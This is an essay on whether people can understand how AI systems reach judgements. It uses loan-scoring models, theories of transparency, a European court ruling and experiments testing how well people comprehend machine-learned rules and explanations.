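# Transparency and comprehensibility of human-like machines: can people understand how AI systems reach their judgements?

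## How AI systems reach judgements, and what it means for one to be transparent

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or inform judgements that only people used to make, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a given disease, or whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend. Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect the process that produced such a judgement. Comprehensibility, a separate property, is the degree to which particular people can correctly apply the process to new cases after studying it or a description of it. Computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers study both, largely because the most capable systems learn their procedures from data, and the people who build them often cannot explain how a system reached a particular result.

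Some researchers hope that machines that resemble people will be easier to understand. A machine can resemble people in its results, errors, internal representations, way of thinking or outward manner, and it can do so in one of these ways without the others. We need some understanding of how machines reach judgements before we can tell whether any of these resemblances helps.

### One loan decision, made in different ways

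Lending is a good first example because lenders have used everything from rules of thumb to neural networks to judge loan applications. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a public data set from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. It holds about 10,000 homeowners' applications for a line of credit secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each applicant. The task is to predict whether the applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years of opening the account.

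A loan officer could follow a hand-written rule to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year or whose card balances exceed 80% of their limits. Somebody chose each condition, and that person can be asked why. Traditional credit scores are similar but more elaborate. Chen and colleagues describe how banks built them by hand from sub-scores that a reader can examine separately. FICO's score gives 35% of the weight to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to length of credit history, and 10% each to new credit and mix of credit types.

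A computer can also find a short rule by itself, by searching past cases for conditions that separate good payers from bad. Researchers at IBM won a FICO competition with one, which *TED* (2018), a paper on teaching machines to explain their decisions, reproduces in full. It predicts that an applicant will pay on time in either of two situations:

- she has at least 23 accounts in good standing, an "external risk estimate" of at least 70, and card balances at no more than 63% of her limits;
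- she has at most 22 accounts in good standing, an external risk estimate of at least 76, and balances at no more than 78% of her limits.

The rule is right 72% of the time. An applicant with 25 good accounts, an estimate of 68 and balances at 50% fails, and she can see that two more points on the estimate would have changed the result. Anyone can also find a fault in the rule by working through it by hand. Someone with 22 good accounts, an estimate of 77 and balances at 70% passes, but with one more good account she would fail, because the ceiling on balances drops from 78% to 63%. Chen and colleagues point out that lending models must, for legal reasons as well as for clarity, have each factor raise or lower the risk as it should. Here an extra good account, which is a sign of reliability, counts against the applicant.

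A neural network uses the same 23 facts, but its calculation is much harder to follow. It consists of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, called weights, and adds up the products. In a common design, it then passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer of units works on the applicant's data, the next layer works on the first layer's results, and a final unit turns its inputs into a probability of default. Nobody writes the weights, which start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on a past applicant and compares the output with what that applicant did. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts every weight accordingly. It repeats this many thousands of times with other applicants.

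A network for the FICO data with two layers of 50 units, which is tiny by present standards, has 3,801 adjustable numbers (counting one constant for each unit). Suppose the lender prints them all and gives them to an applicant whom the network has turned down. Given a calculator and a week, she could reproduce the refusal, but she would still not know why it happened. The units don't correspond to anything she could name, since each unit in the second layer responds to a mixture of 50 results, each of which is a mixture of her 23 facts. She can't interpret a single weight in isolation either, because whether a large weight on late payments counts for or against her depends on the weights in later layers. Reordering the 50 units of a layer, along with their connections, would even change the printed list without changing what the network computes. Some of what she is reading therefore depends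 only on the random values the network started with and has no bearing on her case.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel makes the same point about networks that classify images. An observer can trace every unit's response in a smaller network and so predict the output, but still does not know why the network succeeded or how much each unit contributed.

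According to *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), a major obstacle to using deep networks in credit risk is that people cannot assess whether the networks' workings make sense. The paper trains a network on home loans, half of them defaults, and offers a partial solution. If each unit passes on its total when that is positive and zero otherwise, the network's output for any one applicant is a weighted sum of her data. A different sum applies once her data change enough to switch a unit on or off. Analysts can extract these sums, inspect them and use them to simplify the network. A network can therefore be analysed, but this takes further work and produces a new description that a reader does not get from the weights alone.

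A lender may not need the network at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that attempts to explain opaque models after the fact are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build models people can interpret from the start. Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, report evidence that a carefully designed additive score may be as accurate on loans as more opaque methods. That seems quite plausible for a table of 23 facts, but it is much harder to see what the short, readable alternative would be for a system that has to hold a conversation.

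### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It takes in text that has been split into words and fragments of words and converted to numbers, and it outputs a probability for every fragment that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Large models have many billions of weights. Developers train them first on huge collections of writing, then on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. The resulting models underlie today's AI assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). Given a loan file, such a model can write a page of ordinary English that weighs the missed payments against the long credit history before giving a verdict. This step-by-step text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. The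 network generates this text from the same unreadable weights that produce the verdict. Each fragment becomes part of the input for what follows, so the reasoning can influence the verdict, but nothing in the design guarantees that it reports what actually produced the verdict. It may therefore not be the explanation that the applicant with the printout lacked. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately written reasoning reports what produced the verdict, and only experiments can show how faithful a given model's reasoning is.

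### Burrell, Lipton and Creel on transparency

The loan examples suggest that "open to inspection" can mean several things, and researchers have classified these in more than one way.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, identifies three sources of opacity, or lack of transparency. The first is secrecy, which publication can remove. Credit scores are the standard example, because the companies that compute them keep the formula secret and send customers short notices instead. Chen and colleagues quote two notices that one customer might receive together, one with praise for using little of her credit and the other with a warning that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. She could work out from the formula whether to borrow more or less, but not from the notices. The second source is the reader's inability to understand code and equations,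 which education or a hired expert can remedy. The third is the nature of learned systems. Training optimises thousands or millions of numbers together, and the result need not fit what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The refused applicant's difficulty is of this third kind, so a degree in statistics would not remove it.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked what a model would have to be like for people to call it transparent. He found that writers on machine learning were using the word in different senses without noticing, and he distinguished these senses.

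Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time, in their head or on paper. The IBM rule meets this standard easily. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the vagueness hardly matters. He also notes that a large model may need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree, which applies one test after another and branches on the results, may have thousands of branches although any single applicant passes through only ten. He concludes, contrary to common opinion, that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A long enough list of rules, or a linear formula with enough terms, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

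Decomposability means that each part of the model (every input, weight and calculation) has an intuitive explanation, as "balances at no more than 63% of limits" does. Lipton warns against taking even this kind of transparency at face value, because the meaning of a weight can depend on what else is in the model. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, which make people more likely both to get vaccinated and to fall ill.

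Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's remaining sense, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, even for datasets they haven't seen. When Lipton wrote, they had no such proof for deep networks, and he thought nobody understood why the training methods worked as well as they did. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's labels but applies "algorithmic transparency" to any model whose mathematical path from input to output can be fully inspected. A network with published weights would seem to pass that test but fails Lipton's, so two people can disagree about whether the term applies to it.

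Creel's three kinds of transparency follow the levels of a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take an input to an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, on particular hardware and with particular data. She argues that each can exist without the others, and her examples from science support this. Climate models accumulate local fixes that make the program work but have no principled justification, until the program's official description no longer matches what it does. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages discovered coding errors that their field had not known about. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip stored bits and corrupt the data, which reading the code would not reveal.

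Although the accounts use different terms, none treats disclosure as enough. Lipton's tests apply to a model that is already available to inspect, and Creel explicitly sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on opacity that troubles expert builders and users. Both in effect divide Burrell's last source of opacity into parts.

Lipton and Creel differ over which parts of a system transparency covers. Lipton treats the training procedure separately, while Creel's functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the one it produces. Only Creel includes the particular run. Leaving it out is a real gap in Lipton's scheme, because a lender can have a perfectly readable rule and still refuse someone over a mistyped balance. Creel also objects to simulatability as a test. A program may contain one path that anybody can follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message,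 while the rest is impenetrable, so tracing a single prediction would not make the whole transparent. Lipton may well have meant every path. If so, Creel replies, checking them all requires knowing how the parts work together, which she calls structural transparency.

Writers disagree more deeply about whether transparency belongs to the machine or to the person trying to understand it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that the word is used for both. Lack of skill, which Burrell identifies as a source of opacity, is plainly a fact about people. Mihály Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, holds that transparency always depends on the knowledge of the particular person who seeks oversight. He points to a draft engineering standard, IEEE P7001, which treats users, bystanders and experts separately for this reason. Philosophers have not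 settled the matter, and Beisbart (2026) leaves open whether "opacity" should cover many difficulties or name one specific problem. The broader meaning is more useful for asking what people can understand. In that sense, opacity is any lack of transparency, whether it comes from secrecy, the inspector's lack of skill or the nature of the system.

### Published weights and nameless variables

The owners of many language models have published every weight, so anyone with a large enough computer can download and run one. An expert can read the code, check the arithmetic of any unit and repeat any run exactly. Héder finds it odd to call such a network a black box when every bit of it can be examined, and suggests that what people really lack is understanding. The network meets none of Lipton's standards for transparency, because nobody can step through billions of multiplications in reasonable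 time, the parts have no intuitive meaning, and why the training works remains poorly understood. Creel would say that we know how the network carries out its calculation, at least if it is small, but not what procedure it has learned. Publication is still very useful because it lets outsiders run tests that a secret system does not allow, though they may fail to understand the network.

Models other than neural networks can also be hard to understand. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, began with a loan-default model that consists of a single equation. It multiplies 5.91 by the interest received raised to the power 1.19, by the last payment raised to the power −0.85, and so on through all 42 features. Nothing in the model is hidden, but the equation is close to useless as an explanation to a customer.

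They then asked how much of it they could remove. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of features weighted by their exponents, so dropping the features with exponents closest to zero minimises the worst possible change in that sum. One of their simplified versions keeps seven features and records only whether each raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard instead turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth a few points. In their worked example, exponents of 1.4 for credit use, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age become 5, 3 and 1 points. A heavy user of credit who is new in her job but not young scores 8, which is over the threshold of 6, so she is classed as risky.

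On four financial data sets, cutting features barely reduced predictive performance. But fidelity to the original equation could fall faster than performance, so a simplified rule might sort borrowers well while no longer matching the equation. A lender can therefore claim that the seven-feature rule is how it decides only if it actually uses that rule. If it decides by the equation and shows customers the rule, it is describing a different model that often agrees with the equation. Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked finance professionals and AI researchers what they thought of the models. Simplification made the models seem more readable, but people's preferred format varied with their profession, which fits Héder's view that transparency is relative to someone.

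In the opposite case, a model is easy to apply but its inputs are hard to interpret. Suppose a lender approves a loan if variable 14 is above 0.3 and variable 7 is below 2. Suppose also that the variables are anonymous, or that an earlier program calculated each one from dozens of measurements. A rejected applicant could check that the lender applied the rule correctly, but she wouldn't know what counted against her, or whether it was a legitimate reason to reject anyone. Lipton's decomposability excludes such models for this reason, while simulatability alone is too weak to rule them out.

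Milder versions are common. The IBM rule is easy to follow, but one of its inputs is opaque. This input, the "external risk estimate", is a single figure that combines other markers of risk and comes already calculated in the data. An applicant who fails by two points on it learns where she fell short but very little about why.

### The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The difference between disclosing an algorithm and explaining a decision has come up in European law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to supply it. The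 firm objected that this would reveal trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which seems inconsistent with the refusal. In Creel's terms, CK lacked run transparency because she could not find out what had happened in her particular case, whatever the general method was.

A Viennese court asked an expert what CK needed, and the expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The court then referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex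 formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining. If the firm believes that trade secrets are at stake, it must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law may not automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is involved.

So the printout of 3,801 weights would not satisfy the Court, and neither would the 42-feature equation. The judgment requires an explanation because people must be able to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they contest it. A firm can disclose everything and still fail to meet this requirement if the person affected cannot understand the disclosure.

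It is less clear what would satisfy the Court. It suggested that the Viennese judges might accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A reader can work this out from the IBM rule itself. With a neural network, the lender can get a similar answer by changing an input and running the network again, without understanding any of the weights. A firm could plausibly meet the legal standard this way even if its own engineers did not know what procedure the network had learned. The answer would also be what Héder and others call a local explanation, which applies to one applicant and people much like her. CK could use it to dispute her refusal, but it would help her find a fault like the one in the IBM rule only if her own case happened to be close to that fault.

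*Seeing without knowing*, an article on the limits of transparency as an ideal, criticises the habit of treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and govern it. The network's process can be fully visible and still not be understood. The habit is understandable, because seeing a hand-written rule of three lines is almost enough to know how it works and govern it. An auditor can establish whether a system is visible by checking what its owner has released, but someone has to test particular people to find out whether they understand it.

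## What it means to comprehend a machine's reasoning, and how to test it

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed grading learning programs by what they teach people as well as by how well they predict. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate his criteria:

- A weak learner predicts more accurately as it receives more data.
- A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, for example as written rules.
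- An ultra-strong learner also teaches the result to a person, who then performs better than people who have only studied the data.

The neural network trained on loan records meets only the weak criterion, while the program that found the IBM lending rule meets the strong one. To find out whether that program also meets the ultra-strong criterion, someone would have to give its rule to one group of loan officers and the past cases to another, then compare their judgements of new applicants. The test is demanding because even a perfectly readable rule fails if people would have noticed the same pattern without help.

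Researchers largely dropped the part of Michie's scheme that concerned human understanding. Muggleton and colleagues' explanation is that accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so definitions of machine learning from the 1990s mentioned only accuracy, which ended up favouring statistical methods over those that produce readable rules. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI systems that do research, because teaching connects what a machine discovers to what scientists understand.

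### A measure of comprehensibility

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it, some of which require inference. In their version, people read a program instead of a passage. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S,P), as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of it. The cases are a random sample from the program's domain.

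Since the cases are new, memorising old answers doesn't help. The reader also has to answer without looking at the program, whereas Lipton's simulatability lets her keep the model in front of her while she works through the calculation. Because the definition mentions S, a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. It might score 0.9 with programmers and 0.5 with loan applicants, much as Héder's view of transparency would suggest.

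Companion measures include inspection time, which is how long people study the program, on average, before they apply it. Another is predicate recognition. Predicates are the names that a program uses for properties and relations, such as "mother". If the program uses a meaningless name like "p1" for a familiar relation, predicate recognition is the proportion of people who can say what the relation is. A third measure, textual complexity, is the total number of predicates, functions and variables in the program, including repeats.

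A small example shows how these fit together. Suppose a program has studied some family trees and learned a relation that it calls p, which it defines in two lines:

- p(X,Y) holds if X is a sister of Z and Z is the mother of Y.
- p(X,Y) holds if X is a sister of Z and Z is the father of Y.

The relation p is "aunt". In logical notation each line contains three predicates and six variables, so the textual complexity is 18. Ten people study the two lines for a couple of minutes. Ten others see only a family tree and eight pairs of names, each marked as an example of p or not. Everyone then judges ten new pairs from another family. If Ruth is Paul's sister and Paul is Mia's father, the right answer is yes for (Ruth, Mia) and no for (Mia, Ruth).

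Suppose people who studied the rule get 9 out of 10 right on average, so C(S,P) is 0.9, while those who saw only examples get 6, little better than the 5 expected from guessing. The rule therefore raises accuracy by 0.3, and the program is ultra-strong for this population. If seven of the ten people who studied the rule can also say that p means "aunt", recognition is 0.7. But aunts are a familiar concept, so people who saw only the examples might well have spotted the pattern and scored 0.95. The program would then fail Michie's strictest criterion by 0.05, even though its rules were just as readable and people applied them just as well.

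### Experiments with learned rules

The programs that Muggleton and colleagues tested come from inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Such a system can also invent concepts to shorten its rules. For example, defining great-grandparenthood using only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules and 96 symbols, because each of the three links can be either. If the system first defines a new relation, p1, which holds between any parent and child, it needs three rules and 24 symbols. However, it has no information about the name people use for this relation, "parent".

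The first experiment tested whether such invented relations help readers. The analysis covered 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student worked through four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor but called each relation p, and answered seven questions about each program. Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" in the rules, while others saw "q1" and "q2". For each student, two of the four programs included the invented relation p1.

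Familiar words helped, but the invented concept mostly did not, even where it made the program much shorter. Its only possible benefit was for great-grandparent, among students who had nameless relations and had not yet been asked to name p, and chance alone would produce such a result about 9 times in 100. Students who could say what p meant answered more questions correctly, though this may be because people who can work out the answers can also work out the name. The hardest program was for ancestor, which is short because it refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), and only 32 students named it correctly.

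So a short program can be hard to follow, and counting its symbols is a poor substitute for testing whether people understand it. The result also suggests that people would make more mistakes applying the lending rule if it referred to "variable 14" and "variable 7" than if it used familiar names.

The second experiment tested ultra-strong learning. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in fictitious chemistry, in which students had to work out which combinations of substances were "exothermic". A learning system called Metagol found the correct rules from a handful of examples. Of 22 students who tried to do the same, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the comprehension questions. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a matching set. A separate group of 21 students, who received the rules without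 first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in Michie's sense, and the effect is large. Members of the separate group had not practised on the problem, so practice can't explain their advantage over the unaided students. The unaided score looks oddly low, because five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing those alone should yield 2.5. Students in the first experiment could answer "don't know", and if many did so here, part of the gap reflects their reluctance to guess. The procedure was also looser than the definition, because at least in the first experiment, the program appeared again beside the first question or the request for a name, so the students were not working entirely from memory.

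The participants were students with a background in logic, and the relation was a familiar one presented in an unfamiliar form. The experiment established that, for these students, some relations are hard to discover from examples but easy to apply once stated. It does not show how far this extends to people without such training or to rules with dozens of conditions. Fast-and-frugal trees, which consist of a few yes-or-no questions answered in order, with the option to stop after any of them, would be natural candidates for the same test.

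### Explanations that made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a correct explanation could do harm. As in the aunt example, they measured an explanation's effect by taking the accuracy of people who studied it and subtracting the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. A negative result means that the explanation was harmful.

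The researchers first tried to teach Noughts and Crosses to British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game. Players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines of Noughts and Crosses, but few people would notice.

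A learning program produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories in a winning combination, with the third still free. A player can win in two moves by making a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. She can win in three by making a move that creates one pair, if the opponent's forced block leads to a position where the two-move rule applies.

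Players chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine others, and then chose moves in rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned what a pair was and which of two moves was correct. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, including what was wrong with the worse move. The main analysis compared 29 online workers who received explanations with 29 who did not. All of them were middling players at the start.

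| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| One | No significant difference |
| Two | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits to explain this pattern. One limit is on the number of possible programs a learner must search through to grasp the rules. If she has m templates for rules, p predicates to fill them with, and up to j conditions per rule, then there are at most mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ programs with n rules. The Island Game had four templates, two predicates and up to two conditions per rule, so each extra rule multiplies this maximum by 32. The maximum is 1,024 programs for two rules, about a million for four, and about 34 billion for seven. The three-move strategy takes seven rules when written out. Judging by players' written accounts of their strategies, the online workers could manage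 about two rules and a small group of students about four.

The other limit concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate this by adding up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each step. For example, a board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine fields. An explanation should help only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem from the bare rules of the game. For a one-move win, an explanation saves no effort because it amounts to advice to look for the winning move. According to the theory, such an explanation brings no benefit, whereas one that is too large does harm.

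The theory fits the results, but Ai and colleagues used those same results to estimate how many rules people could manage. A proper test would fix the limit first and then use it to predict which explanations will fail in a new game. The groups were also small, and the trials with ordinary Noughts and Crosses had shown nothing consistent. The three-move result is still a useful warning, because players did worse with the explanation than without it, even though it was correct, came from the rules the machine had learned, and was in plain language with pictures.

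### Can language models write the explanations?

People wrote the templates for the Island Game explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this work in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). They wanted to teach how to find a fault with as few tests as possible, which means choosing tests that split the suspect components as evenly as possible. If any one of eight components in a circuit might be faulty, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. A test that separates one component from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits on average.

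A logic-learning system derived this strategy from example circuits. Language models specialised for code then paraphrased its programs, and a second kind of model turned the paraphrases into an explanation. Other models scored the new explanations higher than hand-made templates, including those from the Island Game. Researchers then chose from the highest-scoring quarter, and had to reject some explanations that left out the structure of the circuit altogether.

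The trial analysed results from 144 people. Forty learned by themselves, 62 read the generated explanations, and 42 read short ones written by experts. All trained on circuits and then took 15 test problems about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any kind of problem. An unplanned analysis covered the 56 people who did well on their first problem. Among these, the expert explanations led to clearly better choices on circuits than self-study or the generated text. The generated text was no better than self-study.

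Ai, Langer and colleagues suspect that the generated explanations were too long for the task, which would fit the cognitive window. That is plausible, but the expert versions didn't help people overall either, so the strategy may be hard to teach in a short session. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old, and newer ones may write better lessons. The judges' failure is more worrying, because they rewarded helpfulness, depth and detail, and their scores did not predict whether anybody learned anything. A developer who used such scores to improve explanations could keep raising the scores without making the explanations more useful.

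### The feeling of understanding

People are also unreliable judges of their own understanding. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. They had overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

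Trying to explain something may partly make people more modest about their knowledge in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, then also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining a zip can't reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow, so this result casts doubt on the usual interpretation that people lower their ratings because they discover gaps in their knowledge. On either account, people's first ratings were a poor guide to what they could explain.

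*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, uses Keil's experiments to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that scientists, too, may think they understand more than they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they can easily look up, so readily available answers from AI could make the illusion worse.

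Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared feeling with performance directly. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. Class A curves contained a particular peak and class B curves a particular valley, hidden among random ups and downs. Coloured highlighting, of a kind engineers often use to explain neural networks, was meant to show which part of the curve had determined its class. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the classification of 20 more. Because there was no real AI, the researchers could control exactly how accurate the highlighting was.

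With perfectly placed highlighting, people correctly predicted 69% of the classifications on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They were split between those who did very well and those who had learned almost nothing. When only 70% of the highlighted area was in the right place, the average fell to 54% and nobody got more than three-quarters right. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was perfect. In practice, users rarely know how accurate an explanation is, so developers can learn little from their satisfaction.

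The experiment also shows a limit of C(S,P). The measure captures how well people comprehend a program or a description of one, and a reader can fully understand a description that misrepresents the machine. This was not a problem with Metagol's rules, because they were what the machine had learned. It is a problem with highlighting on a neural network and with a language model's written reasoning, which a reader may follow perfectly even if it did not produce the verdict.

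### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Even with an accurate description, people may learn to predict a model without learning when to distrust it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that adds up weighted features. For some people the formula used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and for others it used eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the rest saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the formula was presented.

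As expected, people who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. People who could see all eight weights were worst, even worse than those who saw no weights, so transparency reduced their comprehension. People also did not follow the visible two-feature formula more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have made better estimates by accepting either formula's predictions.

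The most surprising result involved an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula valued far too highly because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not, even though the weights should have helped them notice the error. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States as a whole.

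The later experiments suggest that people who saw the model's weights were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the bathrooms. When people estimated the price themselves before seeing any model, those shown the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The harm therefore comes from how and when people see a model's workings, and designers can reduce it. But a designer who tested only whether people could predict the model would have chosen the clear, two-feature version and missed the problem.

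### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few developers of explanation methods run tests like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database of academic work. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included one.

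The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for phrases such as "human evaluation", "user test" and "end-user feedback", but its terms did not include "study". It would not have counted a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", as the abstract by Baer and colleagues does. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated their method with users, but say that even a tenfold error would raise their own figure only to 7%. By either figure, most claims that a method makes AI understandable are not backed by evidence about people's understanding.

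Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some evaluations only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), which describes a survey on explanations of image recognition, warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires. Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, such a questionnaire may show that people like an explanation but not that they learned anything from it.

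### Using a rule and knowing why it holds

A critic may object that even the best of these tests measures the wrong thing, because people can apply a rule without knowing the reason for it, as a clerk can apply a tax table without knowing what the tax is for. The students in the chemistry experiment could use Metagol's rules to say what was exothermic, but they could not have explained why only those combinations gave off heat, because the chemistry was made up.

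Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that being able to predict a system's results is not enough if we don't know why we get them. If a bank tells an applicant that the algorithm returned a "no", it has given her a reason for the refusal but not an explanation. In their view, a reason becomes an explanation only when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the person act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on who is asking and why. In everyday language, asking how something works can also mean asking how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works while trying to connect a phone to it, and who wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. People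 may come to feel that they understand a mechanism because they can operate the device.

Experiments support the objection. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, only 14 of the 51 people who saw perfect highlighting could say that the AI was looking for peaks and valleys, and some of those who predicted its decisions well described the wrong pattern. In the Island Game, online workers who had received explanations described the two-move strategy well in only 2 of 37 written answers, although explanations had improved play in positions that involved it. The researchers mostly asked about moves that players had got wrong or hesitated over, which would lower the figure. Using a pattern or strategy correctly and describing it correctly are separate abilities, and C(S,P) measures only the first.

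The objection, however, combines two separate questions. The first is why the machine gave this result, which a person who understands its actual rule can answer. An applicant who fails the IBM rule by two points on her risk estimate knows what decided her case. The second is why the rule should hold in the world, such as why people with 23 good accounts should repay more reliably than people with fewer. The machine may be unable to answer this, since it adopted the rule because it fitted past data. It would be unfair to call the machine's reasoning incomprehensible just because it doesn't include an economic explanation.

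The second question matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the rule. A reader with a perfect score on C(S,P) will reproduce a faulty rule's mistakes as well as its correct answers. She has to know what good accounts are evidence of to notice that the IBM rule wrongly penalises an extra one. A buyer has to know that bathrooms usually add value because they come with larger and better homes, and that a one-bedroom apartment gains little from a third, to reject the price of the apartment with three bathrooms. Researchers can also test this kind of understanding by including cases the rule gets wrong and recording whether people object. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model did no better on this test.

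## What makes a machine human-like: its results, its errors or its way of thinking

A formula that adds $350,000 for every bathroom does not value a home as a buyer would, so it is tempting to think that people would find a more human-like machine easier to follow. Whether they would depends on what the resemblance consists of. Some machines resemble people only in outward manner, for example by having a face or a friendly voice. Others resemble them in what they decide or in what goes on inside:

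- A machine may reach the same results, as when a loan program approves nearly all the applicants whom an experienced loan officer would approve.
- It may make the same errors, and so approve the officer's bad loans along with her good ones.
- It may have similar internal representations, so that two applicants who seem alike to the officer also have similar descriptions inside the machine.
- It may go through the same steps of thought, checking the same facts in the same order and stopping where she would stop.

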